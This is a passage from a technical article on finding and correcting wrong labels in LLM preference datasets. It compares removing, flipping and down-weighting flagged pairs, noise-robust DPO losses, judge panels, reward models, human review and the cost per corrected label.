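| Flags that are right | 57% | 62.5% |
| Wrong labels the judge misses | 500 | 1,250 |
| Wrong after flipping | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong after removal | 7.7% | 15.6% |

The run with shared mistakes looks better because it has fewer flags and a larger share of them are correct. But removing the flagged pairs leaves an error rate twice as high as in the run without shared mistakes. In the extreme case, where the judge errs only on pairs that the annotators also got wrong, it raises 500 flags, all correct, and misses 2,000 wrong labels. Checking flagged pairs can't expose this problem, because the shared mistakes are all among the unflagged pairs.

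### One flag rate fits many error rates

It is tempting to read the share of flagged labels as the share of wrong ones. In CHH-RLHF, GPT-4 contradicted 28.8% of the training labels on which it reached a clear verdict. Solving the flag-rate formula for e gives

$$e = \frac{\text{flag rate} - (1-a)}{2a - 1}$$

so the answer depends on how accurate GPT-4 was.

| GPT-4's accuracy | Implied label error rate | Flags that are right | Wrong after flipping |
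|---|---|---|---|
| 71.2% | 0% | 0% | 28.8% |
| 80% | 15% | 41% | 20% |
| 90% | 24% | 73% | 10% |
| 100% | 28.8% | 100% | 0% |

When Liu and colleagues built CHH-RLHF, they kept the pairs that GPT-4 contradicted as correctly labelled data, presumably with GPT-4's choice as the new label. This would have cut the error rate from 24% to 10% if GPT-4 was right 90% of the time, but raised it from 15% to 20% if GPT-4 was right 80% of the time. The flag rate is the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell whether relabelling reduced the errors.

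Shared mistakes widen the range further. If GPT-4 was 80% accurate and made the same mistake as the crowdworkers on 10% of pairs, the implied error rate would be 29% instead of 15%. A developer needs some gold labels to tell these cases apart.

### Flipping only the confident flags

The arithmetic so far treats all flags alike, but the judge's confidence varies between verdicts. A finer policy flips a label when the judge has high confidence that it is wrong, and removes the pair when confidence is low.

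The same 80% accuracy on the same 10,000 pairs could come from a judge that is 92% accurate on 6,000 pairs where it reports high confidence and 62% accurate on the other 4,000. If a quarter of the labels are wrong in each group, 79% of the high-confidence flags are correct. Only 35% of the low-confidence flags are correct, so for those pairs the recorded label is still more likely to be right.

| Policy | Pairs left | Wrong | Value in clean pairs |
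|---|---|---|---|
| Flip every flag | 10,000 | 20.0% | 3,600 |
| Remove every flag | 6,500 | 7.7% | 4,650 |
| Flip confident flags, remove every unsure pair | 6,000 | 8.0% | 4,230 |
| Flip confident flags, ignore unsure ones | 10,000 | 14.8% | 4,960 |
| Flip confident flags, remove unsure flags, keep the rest | 8,240 | 10.4% | 5,160 |

The third policy does poorly because it also discards 2,240 pairs on which an unsure judge agreed with the label, and even an unsure judge's agreement is some evidence that the label is correct. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a similar loss in practice. It uses a small classifier on a model's activations to label pairs, and filtering these labels by confidence shrank the dataset faster than it improved the labels.

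Evidence from reward models supports treating pairs with doubtful labels differently from pairs whose labels are clearly contradicted. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs in Anthropic-HH by how strongly ten reward models supported each label, split them into tenths, and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance on the validation set, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Flipping the labels in the lowest two tenths made them useful training data. Flipping the next two would probably have helped little, if at all, because their labels were not consistently right or wrong.

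The policy works only if the judge's confidence predicts whether it is right. Landesberg tested two ways of getting a probability on 490 pairs: asking the judge to state one, and reading the probability it assigned to its answer token. When the stated probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.88, and the favoured response won 76% of the time. When the token probability was above 0.8, it averaged 0.98, but the favoured response won only 61% of the time. Stated probabilities between 0.6 and 0.8 were no better than chance, with a win rate of 46%.

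Older advice favoured token probabilities over asking the judge to state its confidence, and this may still hold for older or smaller judges. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found on three benchmarks that asking for a stated confidence improved calibration, but only flagship models released after the start of 2025 stayed as accurate when asked this way. In *SCOPE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) found that for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones, while token probabilities had some success.

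One method combines the judge's probability with a check for position bias. It shows the judge the pair in both orders and averages the two probabilities given to the same response. If the judge gives a response a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.25 when it comes second, the average is 0.60, which correctly marks the verdict as doubtful.

They then use pairs with trusted labels to choose the cut-off. For a maximum error rate α, they pick the most generous threshold at which the accepted verdicts satisfy

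$$\text{wrong verdicts} \le \alpha \times \text{accepted verdicts} - 1$$

With α = 10% and 200 accepted verdicts, at most 19 may be wrong, rather than 20, because one error is reserved for the next, unseen pair. This makes the 10% limit hold on average for new pairs of the same kind. In tests on 2,000 pairs per benchmark, half of them used to set the threshold, between 9.7% and 9.9% of accepted verdicts were wrong.

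The limit covers all accepted verdicts, most of which agree with the label, so it doesn't guarantee 90% precision among flags. To control bad flips, a developer can apply the same rule to flagged pairs alone, counting a flag as an error if the recorded label was right. This takes more gold labels, because only some of the checked pairs will be flagged.

### Building the doubt into the training loss

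A threshold still forces a yes-or-no decision. The alternative is to keep every pair and let the training loss reflect the chance that its label is wrong. Write L for the DPO loss with the recorded label, L′ for the loss with the label reversed, and p for the probability that the model in training currently gives to the chosen response being better. There are three common formulas, each with an error probability ε:

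$$\text{smoothed:}\quad (1-\varepsilon)L + \varepsilon L'$$

$$\text{noise-corrected:}\quad \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L - \varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

$$\text{mixture:}\quad -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)\big]$$

The smoothed loss, called conservative DPO (cDPO), trains the model to prefer the chosen response with probability 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2, training lowers this probability whenever it exceeds 80%.

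Chowdhury and colleagues introduced a noise-corrected loss, rDPO, which subtracts the loss for the reversed label instead of adding it. If annotators reverse a fraction ε of labels at random, the terms for the wrong label cancel on average, leaving exactly the loss the developer would have had with clean labels. However, the corrected loss is noisier, and the formula stops working as ε approaches one half.

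The mixture loss comes from FA-DPO, the method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025). It is the negative log of the probability of the recorded label, assuming annotators reverse the true preference with probability ε. Chowdhury and colleagues use one ε for the whole dataset, whereas Xu and colleagues predict ε for each pair from the response lengths, how predictable the text is to the model, and the gap in implicit reward.

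A judge could supply the per-pair number instead, but that number doesn't fit all three formulas. In the noise-corrected loss, ε is the chance that an annotator reverses a label, given the true answer. A judge's verdict instead gives the chance that a label is wrong, given that the judge disagrees with it. In the worked example that chance is 2,000/3,500, or 4/7. Putting 4/7 into the noise-corrected formula gives 4L′ − 3L, which puts very large weights on a pair whose label is almost equally likely to be right or wrong.

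The table shows how hard each treatment pushes the model on such a flagged pair. Positive numbers mean a push towards the recorded chosen response, and negative numbers mean a push towards the rejected one. The columns give how much the model currently favours the chosen response, in units of implicit reward.

| Treatment of a flag that is right 4 times in 7 | Lead −2 | Lead 0 | Lead +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
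| Keep the label | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Flip | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.88 |
| Remove | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip with weight 1/7 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.13 |
| Smoothed loss, ε = 4/7 | 0.31 | −0.07 | −0.45 |
| Mixture loss, ε = 4/7 | −0.03 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Noise-corrected loss, ε = 4/7 (a misuse) | −3.12 | −3.50 | −3.88 |

The smoothed and mixture losses have the same effect only when the model has no preference between the two responses. If the model already clearly prefers one, the smoothed loss pushes it back towards indifference. This is appropriate when the responses are equally good, but not when one is clearly better and the developer doesn't know which. The mixture loss changes the model's preference only slightly.

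The mixture loss also accounts correctly for the judge's verdict. For a flagged pair, the probability of the observed label and verdict is (1 − e)(1 − a) if the chosen response is truly better and ea if it is worse. Weighting these by p and 1 − p and rescaling gives the mixture formula, with ε equal to the flag precision. For an unflagged pair, ε is the error rate that remains after removal, 7.7% in the example. Like the rest of the calculation, this assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the label errors.

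Developers who don't want to change the loss function can get most of the benefit by flipping a flagged pair and multiplying its loss by (2 × flag precision − 1), which is 1/7 here. If the precision is below one half, this weight is negative, and they should instead keep the recorded label and use the weight's absolute value.

No one has directly tested any of these three losses with a judge's probability as ε. *TUR-DPO* (2026) comes fairly close. It calibrates a judge on 200 examples per domain, each labelled by two people, and keeps ties and uncertain pairs but gives them less weight. However, it uses the judge to build new pairs for reasoning and question-answering tasks, not to check existing labels.

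### Estimating the doubt without a judge

The model in training also has an opinion about each pair, and a developer can use it in place of a judge. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, start from an assumed reliability η for each annotator, such as 0.9. For every pair, they combine it with the model's probability p to estimate the chance that the label is right:

$$w = \frac{p\,\eta}{p\,\eta + (1-p)(1-\eta)}$$

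They then train on wL + (1 − w)L′ and move η towards the average w of that annotator's labels. The two steps alternate throughout training. If the dataset doesn't record who labelled what, they treat all the labels as coming from one annotator.

With η = 0.9, a label has a weight of w = 0.90 when the model scores both responses equally. The weight falls to 0.55 when the model scores the rejected response 2 units of reward higher, and to 0.14 at 4 units. For DPO, the formula implies that low weights weaken the net push towards the recorded response, whereas Cao and colleagues describe them as reversing the direction of training. The net push is w − p, which stays positive as long as η is above one half. When the rejected response scores 4 units higher, the push is 0.12, compared with 0.98 in ordinary DPO.

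RE-PO weakens suspect labels instead of reversing them. Its update is the same as that of the mixture loss with ε = 1 − η, where ε is the probability that a label is wrong. A judge adds a second source of evidence, which can raise ε above one half and justify reversing the label.

Cao and colleagues report large gains in length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on data derived from UltraFeedback prompts. In this benchmark, a language model compares responses with reference answers.

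| Training method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| DPO with smoothing | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Noise-corrected DPO | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| DPO with RE-PO | 35.5% | 44.1% |

Training on MultiPref, which identifies its 227 annotators, also gave gains of 3.0 and 4.4 points over DPO. But the seven-point gain on Mistral depends on the starting reliability. Starting from 0.99, 0.75 or 0.55 instead of 0.9 lowered the result to about 31%.

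Other researchers had less success with RE-PO. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) compared several methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, and RE-PO won an average of 49.2% of comparisons against plain DPO. They were promoting a rival method, which averaged 60.5%. That method uses the model's own margin to estimate whether each pair is clean, flipped or tied, then reinforces, reverses or neutralises the label accordingly.

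They also tested whether down-weighting alone was enough. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the full method averaged 59.0% against DPO, down-weighting alone averaged 53.4%, and a version that could not reverse labels averaged 51.6%. This favours reversal, but the average covers only four benchmarks, which they chose because the full method's trend was clearest there. On two of the benchmarks they left out, the same model lost to plain DPO.

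Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, repeated the comparison with known errors by reversing 10–30% of 19,852 UltraFeedback labels at random. They measured how often the resulting model beat one trained by DPO on the original labels. They supplied the true flip rate to the smoothed and noise-corrected losses. Their own method, RW-DPO, estimates the reliability of each pair and changes only pairs that the model contradicts.

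| Training method | 10% reversed | 20% reversed | 30% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Smoothed | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Noise-corrected | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Smoothing every label by the same amount did worse than doing nothing. The noise-corrected loss recovered part of the damage.

Much of the gain in the last two rows must come from something other than label repair, because both methods also beat ordinary DPO when Luo and colleagues reversed no labels. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on reversed pairs no more often than chance would predict, yet it scored as well as RW-DPO, whose corrections fell on them more often. Perhaps both methods mainly stop the model from fitting any label too closely. A better win rate is therefore weak evidence that a method identified the mislabeled pairs.

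RW-DPO's flags were right at most half the time, so Luo and colleagues used them to down-weight labels rather than flip them. They also prove a limit on how accurately anyone can tell from a single label whether it was flipped. Suppose someone knows the true reward of both responses and starts with even odds that the label was flipped. Under the Bradley-Terry model, they will still misjudge 12% of labels when the rewards differ by 2, because some unflipped labels favour the worse response.

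Weighting comparisons by less direct signs of reliability doesn't seem to help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) tried signals such as annotators' English proficiency, fatigue or consistency. The weights made no measurable difference to predictions on four preference datasets and made predictions worse on two.

The main risk of judging labels with the model being trained is that it will confirm its own mistakes. If it already prefers long answers, RE-PO will discount the labels that could have corrected that preference. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could assign high confidence to wrong labels. An outside judge also has biases, but they may differ from those of the model being trained.

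### What each choice costs

Removing the flagged pairs discards 35% of the dataset in the worked example. That loss might be tolerable for Anthropic-HH but harmful for a set as small as HelpSteer2. Liu and colleagues had collected 40 million pairs for their Skywork-Reward-V2 models, enough that they could train on just 26 million of them.

**Removing flagged pairs tilts the dataset towards easy ones**, because judges and annotators disagree most where the responses are hard to tell apart. Suppose half of the 10,000 pairs are easy, with 5% of labels wrong and a judge that is right 95% of the time, and half are hard, with 45% wrong and a judge that is right 65% of the time. On average, 25% of labels are still wrong and the judge is still right 80% of the time. Removing the flagged pairs then discards 475 easy pairs and 2,425 hard ones, which cuts the hard share of the dataset from 50% to 36%.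 Of the labels that remain, 11.3% are wrong, nearly all of them on hard pairs, compared with 7.7% if every pair had the average rates.

A reward model trained only on easy pairs can overfit. When Wang and colleagues trained one on only the 10% of the data with the strongest preferences, its training loss fell quickly while its validation loss rose. They concluded that it was learning surface patterns. Softer labels helped in this case, so smoothing may be more useful on the pairs kept after cleaning than on the ones the judge disputes.

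Flipping a pair can also change the text that the model learns to imitate. Many developers fine-tune the model to imitate the chosen responses before preference training, and some preference losses, such as CPO, include a term that does the same. If both responses are bad, as in the burglary pair, flipping the pair trains the model to imitate the tips that were originally rejected.

The developer can avoid this by choosing the text for imitation separately, for instance using only responses that the annotator chose and the judge scored highly. If the developer fine-tunes on the old chosen responses before flipping labels, DPO then has to train the model to avoid responses it has just learned to write.

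Down-weighting keeps all the pairs but complicates training, because the developer needs a probability for each label and training code that can use it. Judge-free methods also need some ordinary training first, because the model's early predictions carry little information. A soft weight also doesn't determine which response the model should imitate. If the developer keeps the original label and stores the judge's scores next to it, they can switch between removing, flipping and down-weighting later without rerunning the judge.

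## Adding more judges, reward models and human review

Removing, flipping and down-weighting all work better when a larger share of the flags are right. A developer can raise that share by getting a second opinion on each pair from another language model, a reward model or a person.

A second reader helps more if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the earlier example, a quarter of the 10,000 pairs are mislabelled and the judge is right 80% of the time. It flags 3,500 pairs, and 2,000 of those flags (57%) are correct. A second judge with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would support 1,600 of the 2,000 correct flags and only 300 of the 1,500 wrong ones, so 84% of the flags that both judges support would be correct.

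In general, the second judge multiplies the odds that a flag is right by

$$\frac{P(\text{second judge disputes the label} \mid \text{first judge's flag is right})}{P(\text{second judge disputes the label} \mid \text{first judge's flag is wrong})}$$

If the judges' mistakes are independent, this ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. A copy of the first judge would support every flag, so the ratio would be 1, and the developer would pay for a second judge without learning anything new.

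### Majority and unanimous votes

Real judges fall somewhere between these extremes. The table below compares voting rules for judges that are each right 80% of the time. In the last two columns, every judge gets the same 1,000 pairs wrong, which make up half of its mistakes, and the other half are independent.

| Flag a pair if the label is disputed by | Flags, independent mistakes | Flags that are right | Flags, half of mistakes shared | Flags that are right |
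|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 3,500 | 57% | 3,500 | 57% |
| Both of two judges | 1,900 | 84% | 2,611 | 68% |
| At least two of three | 3,020 | 74% | 3,154 | 69% |
| All three | 1,340 | 96% | 2,340 | 68% |

When judges make mistakes independently, a unanimous vote gives the most reliable flags, but it misses 1,220 of the 2,500 wrong labels, while a majority vote misses 260. When judges share half their mistakes, about 68% of flags are correct for every panel in the table. Every judge disputes the 750 correct labels among the misleading pairs, so a larger panel would dispute them too.

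By a standard formula for averages, a panel of n judges whose errors have a correlation of ρ is roughly equivalent to n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges. In the shared case above, ρ is 0.44, so eight judges are equivalent to about two independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that number above about 2.25. A developer with gold labels can estimate ρ by counting how often two judges are wrong on the same pair.

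Ryu, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested majority and unanimous votes on grammar correction in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone*. GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.3 each chose between two corrections of the same sentence. On a benchmark with human preferences, they matched people 76.0%, 80.5% and 75.5% of the time. Their majority vote matched people 79.0% of the time, slightly less often than Claude Haiku alone. Unanimous verdicts matched people 83.1% of the time, but they cover only the pairs on which all three judges agreed.

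Ryu and colleagues then gave four people 50 pairs on which the judges were unanimous and 50 on which they split. At least three of the four people agreed on a winner in 31 of the unanimous pairs, and the judges had picked the same winner in 24 of those (77.4%). For the split pairs, people agreed on a winner in 19, and the judges' majority matched them in 11 (57.9%). With so few pairs, this difference could be chance. The clearer difference is that people agreed on a winner less often for the split pairs (38% against 62%). A split vote therefore seems to be partly a sign that the two responses are close in quality, so letting the majority flip the label would often replace one arguable choice with another.

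Agreement within a panel can also be misleadingly high when most questions are easy. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026), in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, used one model's assessments of 2,400 legal answers to build 1,220 preference pairs, then had three other models repeat the assessments. When they rebuilt the pairs from the new assessments, 91.7% kept the same winner and 1.2% reversed. The rest presumably became ties.

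However, 957 of these pairs depended only on whether a response attempted an answer or declined to give one, which is easy to see, and 99.8% of them kept the same winner. The other 263 depended on faithfulness to the source, correctness or completeness, and the published totals imply that only about 62% of those kept the same winner. The models agreed least about faithfulness, with a kappa of 0.38. A developer should therefore measure a panel's agreement separately for each kind of judgement, and should not assume that a label is correct because all four models agree on it.

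Judges can also disagree often and still share a bias. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to choose between versions of a chatbot's answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Each model could also declare a tie, and the researchers compared its choices with people's.

| Judge | Ad labelled as sponsored | Ad not labelled |
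|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight models | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B trained on human choices | 50.5% | 55.8% |

Voting hardly changed the accuracy, even though the average kappa between two models was about 0.4, which might suggest fairly independent errors. One reason is that seven of the eight models favoured putting the advertisement at the end, whether or not it was labelled, while people preferred an unlabelled advertisement late in the answer itself. Ai and colleagues conclude that adding judges doesn't necessarily add "independent measurements" of what people want. A small model trained on human choices did better than the whole panel, so on questions of taste, a developer may gain more from a set of human labels than from a ninth model.

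### Reward models as second readers

A reward model learns what to prefer from labelled pairs, so it may make different mistakes from a judge that follows written criteria. It gives each response a score, and the reward gap is the difference between the two scores in a pair:

$$g = r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)$$

A negative gap means that the reward model prefers the rejected response.

PrefCleanBench includes cleaning methods based on this gap, and others in which six reward models vote on each pair. The committee can flag a pair when most of its members prefer the rejected response, or only when all six do. If each model were 80% accurate and their mistakes were independent, about 95% of the flags supported by at least four models would be right.

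Reward models are rarely that independent. Liu and colleagues, who built Skywork-Reward-V2, found in 2025 that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or had very similar training data. A developer choosing six from the top of a leaderboard could easily get several versions of one model.

The alternative is to train reward models on the dataset that needs cleaning. A reward model can find errors in the labels it learned from because it first learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If most labels favour informative answers, a label that favours an empty one conflicts with that pattern, and the model may still score the rejected answer higher after training on that pair. This works only if training stops before the model memorises individual labels. A developer can reduce the risk that memorisation hides errors by training on half of the data and scoring the other half.

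Wang and colleagues used this approach when they scored Anthropic-HH with ten reward models. They call the mean of the ten score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses "preference strength". GPT-4's judgments mostly contradicted the labels where preference strength was lowest and matched them where it was highest. The table shows one of their examples at each level.

| User's request | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean gap | Standard deviation |
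|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study for a test | Remarks that it's a tough one | Explains several study strategies | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| An outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The models differ most on the size of the gap at the two extremes, but they still pick the same winner, since a mean of −5.86 is almost eight standard deviations below zero. Only the order of the training data varies between the ten models, so combining their scores mostly cancels the randomness of training, but not errors that the annotators made consistently. If crowdworkers kept rewarding replies with dead web links, all ten models would learn to do the same and might flag as wrong the few labels that favoured a reply without one.

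Wang and colleagues flipped the pairs with the lowest gaps and got useful training data for a reward model. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea on the chatbot itself. They trained one reward model on all the original labels of a dataset and flipped every pair with a negative gap. This changed 25% of the labels in Anthropic-HH and 20% in TL;DR, a set of human comparisons of Reddit post summaries. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO on each version and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's responses to those it gave before preference training.

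| Labels used for DPO | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.0% | 59.4% |
| Flipped where the gap was negative | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With about 4,000 test prompts per dataset, sampling noise could explain the gain on TL;DR but not the gain on Anthropic-HH. Flipping a fifth of the TL;DR labels may have introduced nearly as many errors as it corrected.

A judge and a reward model trained on the dataset are useful together because they may have different weaknesses. The judge may disagree with a label because its criteria differ from the annotators', while the reward model may agree with one because it has learned the annotators' biases. The evidence against a label is stronger when both disagree with it, and if only one does, it makes sense to have a person decide.

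### How Skywork-Reward-V2 combines them

The largest published pipeline of this kind is the one behind Skywork-Reward-V2. Liu and colleagues started with 40 million pairs from public datasets and used people, a panel of language models and reward models to clean them. In the first stage, they went through these steps eight times and built up about a million pairs:

1. A language model describes each pair. It records the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice is, and what a good response needs, and writes a guideline for judging that particular pair.
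2. People label a small set of pairs, using these notes and a strict protocol. They must use a search engine to check facts and have a language model run any code, but they make the final decision themselves. Their decisions become the gold labels.
3. The team trains a reward model on labels from language models and tests it on the gold labels to find out where it fails.
4. For each gold pair, a search retrieves similar pairs that nobody has checked yet. It retrieves eight if the reward model got the gold pair wrong. If the reward model gave the correct answer a probability p above one half, it retrieves 8(1 − p), rounded up, so a confident correct answer leads to only one.
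5. A panel of language models labels the retrieved pairs. The prompt includes similar pairs with their gold labels as examples. Each model answers several times, and the team pools the answers first within each model and then across models.

The second stage covers tens of millions of pairs and involves no people. One filter keeps a pair if its label matches the preference of the best reward model from the first stage, and otherwise sends the pair to the panel for a decision. This avoids most of the computation the panel would need, but the filter keeps any wrong label that matches the reward model's preference without further checking.

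A stricter filter uses another reward model, trained only on pairs that people had verified. It keeps a pair only if the label matches the judgment of this model and of either the panel or the best reward model. About 5 million pairs passed without any new labelling.

The two stages kept 26 million pairs and discarded 14 million. Liu and colleagues also tried flipping the labels on discarded pairs and adding them back. A reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks when they trained it on the 26 million pairs, and 88.6% when they added the flipped pairs. In an earlier experiment with 16 million pairs, adding the flipped pairs helped at every stage of the pipeline. Many of the discarded labels must therefore have been wrong, since flipping mostly correct labels would have done harm.

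### What the human labels contributed

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of the pipeline separately, using a single round of the first stage. They started with a reward model trained on a small set of good pairs and added new pairs selected in different ways.

| Who checked the added pairs | Change in average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| A panel of language models | +0.1 |
| The same panel, with similar gold-labelled pairs in the prompt | +0.9 over the plain panel |
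| People | +2.3 over the starting model |

The plain panel's gain is small enough to be noise. Liu and colleagues suggest that their judges may not have been good enough, and stronger models might do better now. They also didn't repeat the comparison over the whole pipeline, where each round depends on the one before.

Human annotators also needed support. In a separate test, the starting model scored 71.0. Pairs checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators also had machine-written notes on each pair, and 3.2 points under the full protocol, with search and other tools. The three sets of pairs already differed by up to 0.6 points before anyone checked them, so the 0.4-point gain may not be real. A quick check by an unaided person may help no more than adding another judge.

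Adding human examples to the prompt is the cheapest of these improvements, and *PrivacyAlign* measured its effect on judges more directly. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether an AI agent's message leaked private information. Average agreement between pairs of models, measured by kappa, rose from 0.47 to 0.71 when the prompt included people's comments on other responses to the same request.

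The judges' accuracy rose less. On 60 responses the researchers had labelled themselves, the judges' average kappa with those labels rose from 0.45 to 0.54 when they saw people's comments on the other response in the pair. The two measurements used different responses, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the difference makes sense because judges that read the same examples will also copy the same errors from them. A unanimous vote is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if each judge had seen different examples, or none.

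People can lose their independence in a similar way if they see a model's verdict before they decide. *PrivacyAlign* had annotators submit their own answers before seeing a machine-written comparison of what each response contained, then let them revise. The comparison contained no judgment about privacy, so it could reveal something an annotator had missed without suggesting a verdict. A developer can likewise hide both the recorded label and the judge's choice from anyone reviewing a flagged pair until that person has decided.

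### Sending the right pairs to people

Since careful review is slow, a developer has to choose which pairs people will read. RLTHF, short for "reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback", uses the reward gap to make that choice. Xu and colleagues designed it for unlabelled data. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. Sorting the pairs by reward gap then produces a curve with two sharp bends.

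Pairs above the upper bend have large positive gaps, so the reward model strongly supports GPT-4o's label, and the method accepts it. If that bend is at +3, the method flips the label of any pair with a gap below −3 without human review, because the evidence against that label is as strong as the evidence for an accepted one. Human reviewers check the doubtful pairs, starting at −3 and working upwards.

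The next reward model trains on the accepted pairs and the human labels. Each human label counts four times because machine labels far outnumber them. At first the method leaves out many of the pairs near the lower bend, where GPT-4o's labels are least reliable, and it brings more of them back in later rounds. The rounds use a random quarter of the dataset, and people label 4% of that quarter in each round. The final reward model then labels the full dataset.

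Human labels for 6% of Anthropic-HH raised the reward model's accuracy on test pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. Accuracy reached 91.8% after another round of training on the fully relabelled dataset. On TL;DR, human labels for 7% of the pairs raised accuracy from 78.8% to 88.0%, and it reached 89.6% after the additional round. Xu and colleagues also trained chat models with DPO on each set of labels and measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred their responses to the starting model's.

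| Source of labels | Anthropic-HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a targeted 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| The reference labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

In a version with GPT-4o mini, accuracy on Anthropic-HH stayed at about 75% after five rounds in which the reward model rechecked its own labels without any human labels. Five rounds with human labels raised it to 87.7%.

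These results probably overstate how well the method works, because no one reread the pairs. The "human" answers were the datasets' existing labels after the flipping described above, in which a reward model changed a quarter of the labels in Anthropic-HH and a fifth of those in TL;DR. RLTHF's reward model therefore had to match labels that another reward model had already made more consistent. An accuracy of 91.8% against real annotators would be surprising, given that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers only 63% of the time. The advantage of targeted over random selection is more convincing, since both used the same reference labels.

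A developer cleaning an existing dataset could start with its recorded labels instead of labels from GPT-4o. The doubtful pairs would then include hard cases as well as mistakes, so reviewers would need a way to mark a pair as having no clear winner.

### Cost per corrected label

None of these studies reports a price per corrected label, so the table estimates one using the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, with 2,500 wrong labels and judges that are right 80% of the time. Each judge costs $0.39 per 1,000 pairs, the 2026 price for GPT-4.1 mini. CHH-RLHF's annotators earned $0.05 for about 20 seconds' work, or $9 an hour, so a careful three-minute review costs $0.45. The estimate assumes that reviewers are right 90% of the time, independently of the judges. Net corrections are the wrong labels repaired minus the right labels broken.

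| Arrangement | Total cost | Net corrections | Cost per net correction | Net corrections if judges share half their mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, flip every flag | $4 | 500 | $0.008 | 500 |
| Three judges, flip on a majority | $12 | 1,460 | $0.008 | 1,190 |
| Three judges, flip only if all dispute the label | $6 | 1,220 | $0.005 | 820 |
| Three judges, flip if all dispute the label, people decide if two do | $768 | 2,012 | $0.38 | 1,330 |
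| One judge, people decide every flag | $1,579 | 1,650 | $0.96 | 1,650 |
| People reread every pair | $4,500 | 1,500 | $3.00 | 1,500 |

The unanimous rule requires fewer judgments than the majority rule because the second judge needs to check only the labels that the first judge flagged, and the third only those that the second also flagged.

Voting is by far the cheapest method per correction, but it leaves at least 1,000 wrong labels in place. Having people settle the two-to-one flags corrects another 552 labels for $756, or $1.37 each. Whether that is worth paying depends on the dataset. Having people reread every pair is the most expensive option, but it doesn't give the best results, because a reviewer who is wrong 10% of the time changes 750 correct labels to wrong ones.

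The ranking changes in the last column, where the judges share half their mistakes. A unanimous vote then flips about 760 correct labels, and nobody sees these errors because people review only the labels the judges disagree on. In this case, having people review every flag from a single judge repairs more labels than the mixed arrangement does. A developer should therefore have people check a sample of the unanimous flags before flipping all of them.

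Another alternative to a panel is to pay for one better judge. At its 2026 price, GPT-6 Astra would judge the 10,000 pairs for about $122. If it were right 90% of the time, flipping every label it flagged would give 1,500 net corrections at $0.08 each. Rereading every pair by hand would give the same number, and three cheaper judges would give fewer, even if their mistakes were independent. On chat, where GPT-6 Astra's measured accuracy was 84%, the net gain would be only about 900 corrections.

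RLTHF's cost per corrected label is harder to estimate. Reviewing 6% of 10,000 pairs means 600 reviews, which would cost $270. If label accuracy rose as much as the reward model's test accuracy did, from 74.7% to 91.8%, those reviews would remove about 1,700 errors at roughly $0.16 each. This estimate leaves out the computing cost of training a new reward model each round and assumes reviewers are as consistent as the reference labels in the experiment.

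## Checking a cleaning run before training

All the estimates of cost and benefit so far depend on numbers that a developer doesn't know at the start: the label error rate, the judge's accuracy, and how often the judge repeats the annotators' mistakes. A small team can estimate them by reading a few hundred pairs.

Software can't replace human readers. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) found in an audit of 400,000 document labels that error detectors trained on a dataset's own labels learn its recurring mistakes. A judge that never trained on the dataset avoids this problem, but it can't detect the errors it shares with the annotators.

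### Reading two random samples

The team draws one random sample from the flagged pairs and another from the unflagged pairs, then shuffles them together. Readers see the annotators' original instructions and the two responses in random order, but not the recorded label or the judge's verdict. They choose the better response or say that neither is clearly better. Two people read each pair independently, and a third settles any disagreement.

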